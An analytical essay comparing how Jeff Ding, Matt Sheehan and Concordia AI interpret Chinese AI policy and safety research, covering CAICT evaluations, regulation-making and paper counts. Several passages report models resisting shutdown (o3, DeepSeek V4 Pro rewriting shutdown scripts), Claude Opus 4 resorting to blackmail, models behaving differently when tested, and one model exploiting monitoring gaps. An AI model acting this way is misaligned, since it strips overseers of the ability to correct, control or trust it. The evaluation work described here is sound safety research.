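A later case allows a closer check of what Ding selects, because Concordia AI's newsletter covered the same ground. CAICT published two reports with nearly the same title within seven weeks, so they are easy to confuse. The first came out on 24 November 2025. Concordia AI summarized it in issue 24, and Ding translated it the following March in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), ChinAI #351. Concordia describes a 58-page report and Ding a 40-page one, but they give identical results for 15 coding models from the same three companies, so they were almost certainly reading the same report or two versions of it. Taibo's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases Research Report* (2026) dates the second report, on governance, to around 9 January 2026. Readers voted for this one, and Ding covered it in ChinAI #343.

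Both newsletters reported that CAICT's November report rated one coding model "controllable", three low-risk, nine medium-risk and two high-risk. Concordia also explained the implications for cyberattacks, reporting that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. It then described how CAICT set priorities by weighing the severity of a harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Under this method, data leaks by chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority. Loss of control over AGI was medium-low despite its extreme severity, though CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Concordia noted that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, even though CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance.

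Ding picked out other experiments and mentioned neither the ranking nor the gap. In a test of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk". Researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly. Ding also pointed out that CAICT had anonymized most of its results, a serious limitation that Concordia's summary leaves out. He had read only half of the document, so he may not have reached the passage on loss of control.

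Concordia reports that CAICT considered loss of control and ranked it fairly low. It also notes, in a single sentence, that foreign evaluations emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Ding's commentary portrays CAICT as a capable product tester that looks for bugs, attacks and forbidden content, and doesn't mention that it held a view on AGI. Concordia's version is more useful for judging whether China might cooperate on frontier risks, and Ding's is better for judging how far to trust the tests.

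Ding and Concordia also translate *anquan* differently. Ding keeps "safety/security" in both titles and the names of individual tests, such as one for AI smartphones. Concordia calls the document an "AI safety report", though it occasionally says "security" when describing the same coding evaluations. It is well aware of the ambiguity, having pointed out in *AI Safety in China: 2024 in Review* that the official English text of the 2024 Third Plenum decision used "safety" where some earlier documents had used "security". Taibo used "Security Governance" in its English title for the January report. An English reader could therefore classify CAICT's work as AI safety, cybersecurity or both, depending on the translator. CAICT's own English name for its main set of tests is "AI Safety Benchmark", which gives Concordia's choice some support.

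Ding missed more in the January report. He worked from a slide version and had translated only the first half when he published issue #343. He mainly stressed how closely its Chinese authors follow foreign research, and he noted that they listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of fast-improving models. He also checked their warning about KawaiiGPT, a black-market hacking tool, and linked to an analysis that found it technically underwhelming.

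The full Chinese text of CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), which Ding translates as "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report", is much closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers. It mentions failures of value alignment and loss of control over the technology in the same sentence. It describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when it faced being switched off. It also discusses models that behave better when they are being tested. The report ends by considering a distant future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and perhaps becomes self-aware, and calls it highly uncertain whether such AI would act in line with humanity's core interests.

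Ding's takeaways include none of this, perhaps because CAICT left it off the slides. His readers did not learn that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank was citing the same experiments that worry people at Western laboratories.

Ding also made a mistake partly because he had read only part of a report. CAICT's benchmark at first tested for things like "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". In summer 2025 Ding concluded that its scope was shrinking, with recent updates mostly about hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. He repeated this in #343, where he said that hallucination tests were the only part of the benchmark mentioned in what he had read so far. The full report describes more than 15,000 coding tests and a new version of the benchmark with a category for frontier issues. In #351 he told readers he had been wrong and had missed the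 detailed coding assessments, which Concordia had already covered. Ding handled the correction well, but for more than half a year anyone relying on him could have concluded that CAICT was losing interest in dangerous capabilities.

### Playing down China's strength

Outside the newsletter, English-speaking audiences mostly know Ding as someone who corrects exaggerations. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, presented Ding's view that China's abilities were overrated as a counterpoint to talk of an arms race. In *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization popular with effective altruists, he explained that the 2017 plan was one in a long series of Chinese technology plans. The magazine Asterisk began its interview with him, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, by asking which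 misconception annoyed him most. Much of his correction was warranted, but an interpreter in this role may be slow to notice when an exaggerated claim starts to come true.

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay Ding wrote with Helen Toner of CSET and Jenny Xiao, argued that China was weaker in AI than Americans feared. It came out in June 2023, when ChatGPT had alarmed members of Congress. DeepSeek's release caught the United States by surprise nineteen months later, according to an essay in American Affairs. The 2023 essay may well have been right about the Chinese models of the time, but anyone who took "illusion" as a guide to the next few years was badly prepared. By May 2026 Ding was pointing out that Perplexity, an American AI company, offered its subscribers a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. He now emphasizes adoption, arguing in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that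 a country's ability to spread a technology through its economy deserves more attention than its ability to invent, and that regulatory obstacles, skills shortages and limited uptake of earlier digital technologies hold China back. DeepSeek doesn't refute this argument, since a country can build an excellent model and use it poorly, but the argument differs from the claim in the 2023 essay's title and will take much longer to test.

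### The quarrel with Anthropic

Ding's argument about adoption also underlies his sharpest attack on another organization, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has a commanding lead in AI. In the other, China is about even with the United States, and the result is "authoritarian AI leadership". The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* explains that Anthropic treats advanced chips as the critical bottleneck. Anthropic wants Washington to stop Chinese laboratories from getting around export controls.

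Ding (2026) replied twelve days later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI #360), an issue that contains no translation. Ding, a former evangelical who still attends church, compared Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and listed seven assumptions he considered unfounded. The issue drew 68 likes, more than twice as many as any other that spring.

Anthropic and Ding disagree mainly about how fast AI's military uses will spread. Anthropic wrote that a government controlling a new model could deploy the model's military abilities "in weeks, not years". Ding answered that general-purpose technologies have never spread that fast. He had studied more than ten of them for a book, and found that electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through its effects on communications, transport and logistics. He also disputed that China would lead in adoption if its models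 caught up, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. The speed matters for policy because the drawbacks of export controls take time to appear. The controls push China to build its own advanced chips and to move supply chains out of Washington's reach. If AI transforms national power within two years, those drawbacks hardly matter, but over ten years or more they could outweigh the benefits.

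Some of his other points are weaker. He mocked forecasts of transformative AI for always putting it two years away, but the fact that earlier forecasts were too early doesn't show that the next one will be. He also remarked that a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books was poorly placed to complain about "distillation", in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. That has no bearing on whether Chinese laboratories distill models on a large scale.

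Ding was fairer to Anthropic in some of the footnotes. The company had suggested that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws, the Communist Party would have had first access. Ding granted this "some validity" because Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might require it. He also allowed that tighter chip controls might be justified despite their drawbacks, but wanted Anthropic to admit that the controls would undermine the cooperation with China on AI safety that the company said it hoped for.

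One reader who had learned a lot from Ding's book objected that he did not take seriously the prospect of massive improvement on a short timeline, and that he was dismissive of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Ding had spent a paragraph on this. He described an OpenAI team of three engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand, and who for a time spent every Friday cleaning up sloppy AI output. He argued that such changes would take far longer to spread through an economy or an army. The example shows well how organizations adapt, but it does not answer the reader's objection, because a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the reorganizing itself. Electricity could not help factory owners work out how to reorganize around it, and the historical record Ding relies on contains no technology that could. Progress since May has been fast enough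 to make the objection more pressing.

The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily also criticized Anthropic that week. Its *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) argued that a technology company had no business advising Washington on how to contain China's AI industry, and noted that Anthropic had been hiring geopolitical analysts. Ding's complaint was about evidence and one-sidedness, and he did not tell Anthropic to keep out of foreign policy, though an engagement skeptic might see him as taking Beijing's side. In the same issue, he said that people should worry about AI surveillance and pointed to his long coverage of it, including an issue three weeks earlier on Chinese universities.

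Ding wrote that he had expected more debate about the paper, but that many of the people best placed to criticize it now worked for Anthropic or hoped to. The remark is uncomfortable for other interpreters, but Ding also has a stake, since his case against Anthropic rests heavily on his own book and published research.

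## Carnegie's account of how Chinese AI rules are made

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment starts from a rule the Chinese government has already issued and traces where each part came from, whereas Ding usually starts from something a Chinese writer has published about AI. Sheehan reads and speaks Chinese and lived in China from 2010 to 2016, working for part of that time as a correspondent for the World Post. In a podcast interview, Differentiated Understanding's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies* (2026), he said that he began focusing on regulation in 2021, when Beijing was starting to issue binding rules. He was betting that if Chinese companies stayed near the frontier, Beijing's domestic rules would have large effects abroad.

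He explained his approach in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) and applied it to two regulations in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024).

### Two beliefs about Chinese rules

According to Sheehan, Western commentators in 2023 tended either to dismiss China's AI regulations, because Xi Jinping and the Communist Party can ignore their own rules, or to use them as "a political prop" for American aims. For example, when announcing his own plans to regulate AI, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival "write the rules of the road".

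Sheehan thought both beliefs had some basis, but that people who held them overlooked the regulations, which imposed real duties. Some companies had to complete more than five separate filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. He also accepted part of the dismissive view, writing in the second paper that the rules give Chinese people meaningful protection from companies but not from the Party and the state.

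As for Schumer's fear, Sheehan doubted that Beijing was trying very hard to write rules for the world. Its first regulation covered recommendation algorithms, which people abroad hardly discussed as an AI problem, and did not contain the words "artificial intelligence". He called global leadership in AI governance a "nice-to-have" for Beijing. That inference is reasonable for the first regulations but less reliable for later years, when China presented governance proposals to the world every July at WAIC.

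### The policy funnel

Sheehan starts with the finished text of a regulation and breaks it into terms, concepts and requirements. He then looks for earlier appearances of each in state newspapers, academic work, company reports and older regulations. He also compares drafts with final versions, checks which agencies signed them and, where he can, asks people who advised on the drafting.

Sheehan arranges the results in a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is a change in the real world, such as a new app or a scandal. Party ideology and Xi's priorities then shape how officials understand the problem. In the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over what to do about it. Finally, the bureaucracy writes the rule, with ministries bargaining over its contents. He warned that real cases "pinball" between the layers, so the funnel is more useful for identifying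 what influenced a rule than for working out the order of events.

In Sheehan's funnel, Xi sets the direction and nobody contradicts him, but other people work out the details. Sheehan agreed that Xi micromanages some policies, such as the crackdown on private tutoring and the "zero COVID" lockdowns, but saw no sign of this in AI regulation up to 2023. State media had not described Xi as directing the rules, as they often do in other areas, and the rules lacked the uncompromising style of his interventions.

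### From a news app to the 2021 rules

The CAC and three other agencies signed China's rules on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021. The key term in the title, "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐), is unusual enough to trace through state media. Between 2014 and 2016, it or a close variant appeared only once every couple of months, mentioned in passing in business and technology stories. Then the number of articles rose, and several attacked Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao chose stories for each user by algorithm and had become China's most popular news app.

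In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine Caijing that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. That same month the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, answered that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms three days in a row. Regulators summoned Toutiao's managers that winter, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. Vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements were also problems, but Sheehan concluded that the Party mainly objected to losing its say over which news people saw. The Party could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story in a newspaper or on a website.

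Turning this complaint into a regulation took more than three years. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance, led in practice by CAICT, to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee drafted a pledge for companies and technical requirements for news apps. A broad regulation on online content followed that December and included some early rules on personalization. A year later the Party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms in a long list of matters that needed legal attention. In August 2021 the CAC published a draft of the regulation.

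The final rules require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to manually adjust their lists of trending topics to suit official priorities. They also give users the right to turn off recommendations. The rules extend beyond news, requiring platforms to protect workers whose schedules are set by algorithms.

Sheehan traced the provision on workers to a September 2020 article in the magazine Renwu about food-delivery riders, who ran red lights to meet delivery times set by algorithms. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. In July 2021 seven agencies told delivery platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one, and the CAC published its draft a month later. Advisers who worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the article was the spark. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told him that changing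 the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, though the riders' work apparently remained gruelling.

The riders' case is the most convincing in either paper because the documents and interviews agree. The link from Toutiao to the regulation depends more on timing and shared vocabulary, but it has so many intermediate steps that coincidence is unlikely.

### Face swaps and chatbots

The 2022 rules on AI-generated media have a similar history. In February 2019 an internet user called "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from an old television drama. The clip went viral, and two months later a legislative committee proposed to ban such swaps in the civil code. Officials and journalists were using the word "deepfakes" at the time. Tencent could profit from AI-generated content across its games and video businesses. In a May 2020 report, it called this use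 of the word unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used that phrase before the report, and by January 2022 it was in the title of the CAC's draft. The report may have partly backfired, because it described many harmless uses of the technology and the regulation covered those as well, including AI-generated text.

The CAC finished these rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and soon decided it needed new ones. Its April 2023 draft required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan thought developers might find impossible. The final version, in July, was much less restrictive. But in practice officials became stricter about the algorithm registry, which the 2021 rules had created as a simple record of what companies were running. They began to withhold acceptance until a model satisfied them, so the registry became more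 like a licensing system.

### How Americans used the account

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry to China's benefit. Toner, Xiao and Ding opened their essay *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* with that warning. According to CSET's summary, they thought the fear was overblown because Chinese AI lagged behind and relied heavily on American research. *Regulate or Compete?*, a forum post on the same question, concluded that the American lead and the risks of AI were both large enough to justify guardrails, even ones that stifled innovation.

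Sheehan also argued in Foreign Policy that Western governments "can actually learn a lot from China's approach to governing AI". Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* quoted the line to support talks between Western and Chinese regulators. In his 2023 paper, Sheehan had mainly recommended studying tools such as the registry, which a democracy could use for its own purposes. A blogger replied in The Glittering Eye's *The Cafeteria Approach* that it was naive to pick features from a very different society as if from a menu.

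The idea of a race with China remained popular. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement saying "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. In May 2026 Trump called off signing an executive order on AI because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, as Dang and Quaggin reported in *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China*. He signed a lighter version on 2 June. It created a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful models 30 days before their release, down from 90 days in the earlier version.

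The next day Sheehan published *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026). He wrote that China had operated under the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years, and in that time had "largely caught up with the United States in AI technology". He said the rules had not caused this, because capital, researchers and computing power mattered far more than policy. He added that the testing requirements had at first slowed the release of Chinese models. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. But he thought Beijing had limited the damage by issuing narrow rules quickly and revising them, and by meeting companies so often that officials came to understand the technology.

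This is a good answer to the claim that a country cannot regulate AI and stay competitive, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. It doesn't show that the rules barely slowed Chinese companies, because nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without them. The rules he describes also deal mostly with the content AI products produce and how the products affect users. Western safety researchers are usually more interested in testing for dangerous capabilities, and China's experience provides little evidence of how much a binding rule on such testing would slow companies. The article's subtitle, "Beijing regulated AI—and then Chinese AI companies took off", suggests that regulation caused the companies' success, a claim Sheehan rejects in the text.

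In 2023 Toner and her co-authors said that because China was behind, fear of China was no reason to avoid regulation. In 2026 Sheehan said much the same on the grounds that China had caught up. Both may have been right about their own year, but an opponent of regulation could fairly ask whether any Chinese result would have counted against the case for it. Sheehan's argument would have failed if the gap had widened, which he recalled had looked likely in mid-2023.

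### How his forecasts held up

Sheehan wanted the method to predict rules as well as explain them. His boldest forecast was about a national AI law. The State Council had announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a draft, and Sheehan expected the law to be a "capstone" like the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, which had built on years of narrower internet rules. He wrote that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision.

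Zhang Linghan, a law professor whom Sheehan had named among the field's notable scholars, pointed out in 2025 that the State Council's new plan no longer listed the draft AI law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law Recent Developments*. The 2026 plan promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, in the translation published by the National Law Review. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that work on the legislation would speed up, but that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

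In 2023, Sheehan presented China's narrow AI rules as groundwork for a comprehensive law that he expected to follow, though he hedged his dates. By February 2024 he was writing that China was still debating whether to have such a law. His 2026 article held up the narrow rules to Americans as an example and counted them among the reasons China had kept innovating, in contrast to the European Union's comprehensive law. China may still adopt a comprehensive law of its own.

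His other forecasts were more accurate. He expected more narrow regulations, and China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content and on AI companions. He expected later regulations to reuse the registry, and they did. He also suspected that the CAC's leading position might weaken as policy moved beyond online content, which was at least partly right. But in 2023 he named the science and industry ministries as likely to gain influence, and did not single out the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), a powerful economic planning agency. In the 2026 interview he said China's leaders had made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy.

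### What the documents leave out

The CAC publishes only a fraction of what companies submit to the algorithm registry, but Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, learned more about these submissions from the registry's user manual. Its screenshots show that companies have to list the datasets they used for training and state whether their input data includes biometric or identity information.

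The drafting is much harder to see. "Most of this process happened behind closed doors," Sheehan wrote in the 2024 paper. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation, and it doesn't always publish their names. Sheehan sometimes has to infer which CAC bureau led the work by looking at which one collects public comments. He could not find out how "deep synthesis" got from Tencent's report into the CAC's draft. He offers two possible origins for the registry, a Chinese legal scholar's 2016 proposal and a New York City directory of algorithms that an expert mentioned to the CAC, without choosing between them. The paper's comparison of drafts may also contain an error, since one passage seems to treat the provision on workers as an addition to the final version, while another places it in the August draft.

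Tracing a rule back to its origin is also easier than spotting the origin when it happens. The funnel starts with events such as a public outcry over a new technology. In the interview, Sheehan said that a dispute over Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan had made Chinese officials worry much more about jobs, but that he had "totally missed" it at the time. Chinese policy experts told him about it later.

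### Whether the process looks more open than it is

Some people who repeated Sheehan's account made Chinese rule-making sound quite democratic. In its blurb for *How China Regulates AI*, a podcast episode with Sheehan, ChinaTalk asked how the public, companies, academia and "civil society" end up "directly influencing" important regulations. Western readers would expect "civil society" to include independent unions and campaign groups. But Sheehan reported that police often detained the leaders of delivery riders' strikes, and that the authorities arrested a prominent labour organizer in early 2021 while preparing rules to protect the riders.

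Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, discuss Sheehan's remark about the political prop and argue that Chinese AI governance balances the demands of the state, society and the market. They tested this argument on the protection of minors and content regulation, and acknowledge that politically sensitive areas need separate study. Many of the scholars they criticize think China's digital policy mainly serves the regime. War on the Rocks, an American national security website, likewise stresses that Chinese AI governance embeds the Party's political preferences.

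Engagement skeptics can object that tracing ideas through public sources tends to give outsiders too much credit, which is a more serious objection than that the Party is in charge. The method mostly finds people who publish. Scholars and companies leave articles and reports behind, and some scholars advertise their role as advisers, but a senior official who quietly blocks a proposal may leave no record. The changes that outsiders demonstrably made were also secondary. The Renwu article led to a provision on workers and Tencent supplied a name, but nobody outside the leadership could challenge the Party's control of the news, which was the reason for the 2021 rules.

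Sheehan can reply that he conceded most of this from the start. He called information control one of the overriding aims of the rules and described a debate in which few people go against Party ideology. In the 2026 interview he rejected the idea that Xi sits down and writes the regulations, but added that nobody pushes for things the top leaders oppose. Within those limits, other people fill in the details that determine what a company has to do. The advisers also told him about the Renwu article, and their account did not depend on the published record, though advisers may like to think of the process as responsive.

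I find this reply persuasive for the rules of 2021 and 2022.

It is harder to tell why the generative AI rules were softened in 2023. Scholars and companies had debated the draft in public, which fits Sheehan's account. But he later heard that around the second half of that year, China's leaders decided policy had leaned too far toward control and gave the NDRC its new role. Their reasons reportedly included the weak economy and the evidence from ChatGPT that China was behind. He described the details as "shrouded in secrecy". The published documents would look much the same whether outsiders persuaded the regulators or the regulators sensed that their superiors were changing course.

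The room for debate may also be shrinking. In 2023 Sheehan thought it was unusually large for AI because the subject was technical and new, and ministries had not yet built up interests to defend. He noted that debate narrows as a subject becomes more politically sensitive. By July 2026 Xi himself was talking about the risk of losing control of AI.

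## Concordia AI's reports on AI safety in China

Sheehan relies on Chinese advisers to tell him what the documents leave out, and Concordia AI's staff work alongside such people. Concordia AI advises Chinese committees and conferences, tests Chinese models, and explains Chinese AI safety to foreigners in English. It publishes a newsletter and a series of long reports called *State of AI Safety in China*, which journalists cite for how much safety research China produces.

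### Who founded it and who pays for it

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's biography, *Brian Tse* (2025). When the first *State of AI Safety in China* came out in October 2023, at least some Western readers still knew the organization as Concordia Consulting.

Concordia's legal form is hard to determine. It calls itself a "certified social enterprise", Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a startup, and Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, calls it a consultancy. All three could be accurate, since a young company with a social mission can also sell advice. But in the second edition of its report, *State of AI Safety in China* (2024) by Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Tse, Concordia did not name the certifier or explain how it is registered,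 so readers can't tell from the report who owns Concordia or what happens to any profit.

On a slide about conflicts of interest in the same edition, Concordia repeated that no government or political group funds it, and added that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It said none of this business was related to the report. It did not name the companies, give the amounts they had paid, or say whether foundations or private donors also supported it. The report discusses the safety work of Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu, so readers would want to know whether any of them was a client.

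A Chinese safety organization has few ways to fund itself besides consulting. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) explains that a foreign non-profit can finance work in China only by registering an office there or going through a Chinese partner. It also cites the view of Nick Corvino, who wrote about the subject for ChinaTalk, that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and commercial ones depend on customers. Consulting fees are therefore unsurprising, but they are most likely to come from the companies Concordia writes about.

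Concordia is linked to the effective altruism movement through Ng and Tse. Ng was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ding also worked, according to Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Tse is a policy affiliate of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. Both institutions have been close to the movement. Concordia's 2024 report mentions neither effective altruism nor any grant from the foundations that support the movement. These links help explain why Concordia looks for dangers that worry Western safety researchers, such as loss of control, but they are not evidence of who funds it.

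### The reports and their readers

The 2023 edition was about 160 pages long and covered regulation inside China, international governance, technical research, the views of Chinese experts, companies' voluntary measures, and public opinion. Tse shared it with other participants at the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. Concordia later briefed more than a dozen organizations on it, including Google DeepMind, Brookings and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading Western developers.

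The 2024 edition kept the six subjects but presented them in 107 slides, most with a conclusion at the top and the evidence below. Concordia AI published it on 14 May, the day American and Chinese officials were due to meet in Geneva for their first talks on AI. It released another edition in 2025 and the latest, with an interactive website, on 14 July 2026.

Concordia makes much of this work easy to check by keeping public databases of the governance documents and research papers behind the 2024 report. Outsiders can go through the papers and dispute which ones belong. Concordia also told readers that the report was about safety, not security, and that it would write "AI safety/security" where the Chinese word *anquan* was ambiguous.

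### What Concordia counts as a safety paper

For the 2024 edition, Concordia collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It kept only those about frontier models, by which it mainly meant large models and AI for scientific research. It knew this left out many safety papers on smaller models, but wanted a clear boundary.

Concordia then sorted the papers into four subjects. Alignment covered what AI systems tend to do, and robustness covered how well they withstand attacks and disturbances. "Systemic safety" included preventing scientific misuse and detecting deepfakes. Monitoring included interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, and tests for dangerous abilities. Alignment had the most papers, and relatively few papers were about interpretability.

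Several figures from these counts have circulated.

| Period | Papers | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly April to October 2023 | 6 a month | Seven-month average | Concordia's 2024 report |
| Roughly November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 a month | Six-month average | Concordia's 2024 report |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month | EconoTimes, citing the 2026 report |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month | EconoTimes, citing the 2026 report |

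The near-quadrupling from 15 to 57 in two years is an unreliable measure of growth in Chinese safety research, because it compares an average with a single month. Researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines, so a single month can be unusually busy or quiet. June 2025 and April 2026 are more comparable, because both are single months and both figures come from the same report. The increase between them is a little under 60%, though they fall at different points in the conference calendar.

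Even if Concordia has applied the same rule since 2023, more papers would meet it over time. In 2023, a researcher studying how to fool an AI system might have used a small image classifier, and the paper would not have counted. By 2026, the same researcher would probably be using a large language model. Some of the growth may therefore come from researchers switching models rather than caring more about safety.

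The number of leading research groups Concordia counts can depend heavily on its rule for choosing them. In 2024, it looked at the last two or three names on each paper, since the people who guide the research are usually listed last. A group qualified if one of these people had at least three frontier safety papers. This rule was much stricter than the one used in 2023, so the count fell from 13 groups to 11 even though the monthly number of papers had more than doubled. The figure for 2026 is 28, according to EconoTimes. If the minimum is still three papers, more groups would qualify simply because researchers are publishing more.

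Chinese output has very probably still grown a lot. Changes in method could explain part of the increase, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

Paper counts are less useful for judging how worried China is about AI. The topics Concordia highlighted in 2024 included both watermarking, which marks text as AI-generated, and tests for power-seeking, which reflect very different concerns. The counts also do not show who paid for the research or whether any company used it. Determining whether safety is a growing share of Chinese AI research would require a count of all the other AI papers as well.

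"Chinese" is also a loose category here. One of the 11 groups in 2024 belonged to Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing laboratory of an American company. Another belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company whose safety researchers were in the United States. Including both is reasonable if the question is who does the research, but they are poor evidence about the attitudes of the Chinese state.

Concordia did try to assess research quality. It found that 8 of the 11 groups had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. It called these measures "incomplete and lagging", but still concluded that the groups' future safety research was likely to be of high quality. The measures are weak support for that conclusion, because the awards and citations could be for work on any subject, and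 a distinguished computer scientist can write a mediocre safety paper.

### Findings that do not flatter China

Outside the paper counts, the reports are critical of how China handles frontier AI risks. In 2023 Concordia described Chinese laboratories as largely passive about governing their own frontier risks, and observed that Chinese regulations were not then being used against such risks. In the 2024 edition it found that top leaders were promoting development and safety together "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". The government's main annual report that year did not mention large models. When Premier Li Qiang visited a leading AI laboratory in Beijing, the only mention of safety in the public materials was a brief reference on a slide.

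Concordia looked at how three developers explained the safety of their new models. Zhipu defined safety in terms of harmful, toxic or controversial content. DeepSeek wrote that its ultimate objective was alignment with human values, but its paper on DeepSeek-V2 did not discuss testing the model against any safety benchmark. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, claimed a new method for stopping models from gaming their training, but did not explain how it had measured success. Ant Group said that nearly 20% of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics, a claim Concordia said it could not verify.

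Concordia softened that last point. It suggested that Ant's claim might show that Chinese companies had incentives to improve, and that Ant's work on an international security standard partly supported the claim. An unverified number from a company executive is weak support for either idea.

An outside count from autumn 2026 suggests that disclosure is still rare. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, the firm could match published safety results to only 31 of the models. Only nine models had results published at or before launch. The 857 models must include minor variants, so the 3.6% figure probably understates how often the companies publish results for their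 main models. The companies may also have run tests and kept the results private.

These figures are compatible with the growth in papers because mostly different people are involved. Of Concordia's 28 leading groups in 2026, 20 are at universities. Rising academic output is not a sign that Chinese companies are testing their products more carefully, though a Western reader could easily take it as one.

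### Testing models, including for DeepSeek

Concordia also tests leading models itself, assessing the risks of misuse and loss of control through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes in the tests, because Concordia had launched a new version of the platform at WAIC three weeks earlier.

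In late November, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had paid for. It covers help with cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia said that it had designed and run the tests and interpreted the results, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The two had agreed on the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the outcome.

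Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest models in all five areas, and that the August version was much safer than the one from April. The model could help people find and exploit security flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Without additional guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off, compared with 12% with guardrails. Attackers who adapted their prompts lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

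Concordia advised caution in interpreting the shutdown figures, reporting that V4 Pro often recognized this kind of test as a test. A model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use.

The guardrails matter because users of an open-weight model like V4 Pro can leave them off. As Stan points out, users can also change the model itself. Concordia tested V4 Pro by sending it requests through an API and reading the answers. This method can show how the released model behaves, but not how dangerous a copy would be after someone retrained it.

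Other groups' findings suggest that DeepSeek did not buy a lenient verdict from Concordia. A month earlier, another Chinese safety group had also found V4 Pro safer than earlier versions but still able to disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Stan adds that FAR.AI, an American research group, had called the model's built-in safeguards brittle. The other Chinese group put more stress on deception. It reported that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, whereas Concordia found only a limited ability to act covertly over long periods. The groups ran different tests, so both findings could be right.

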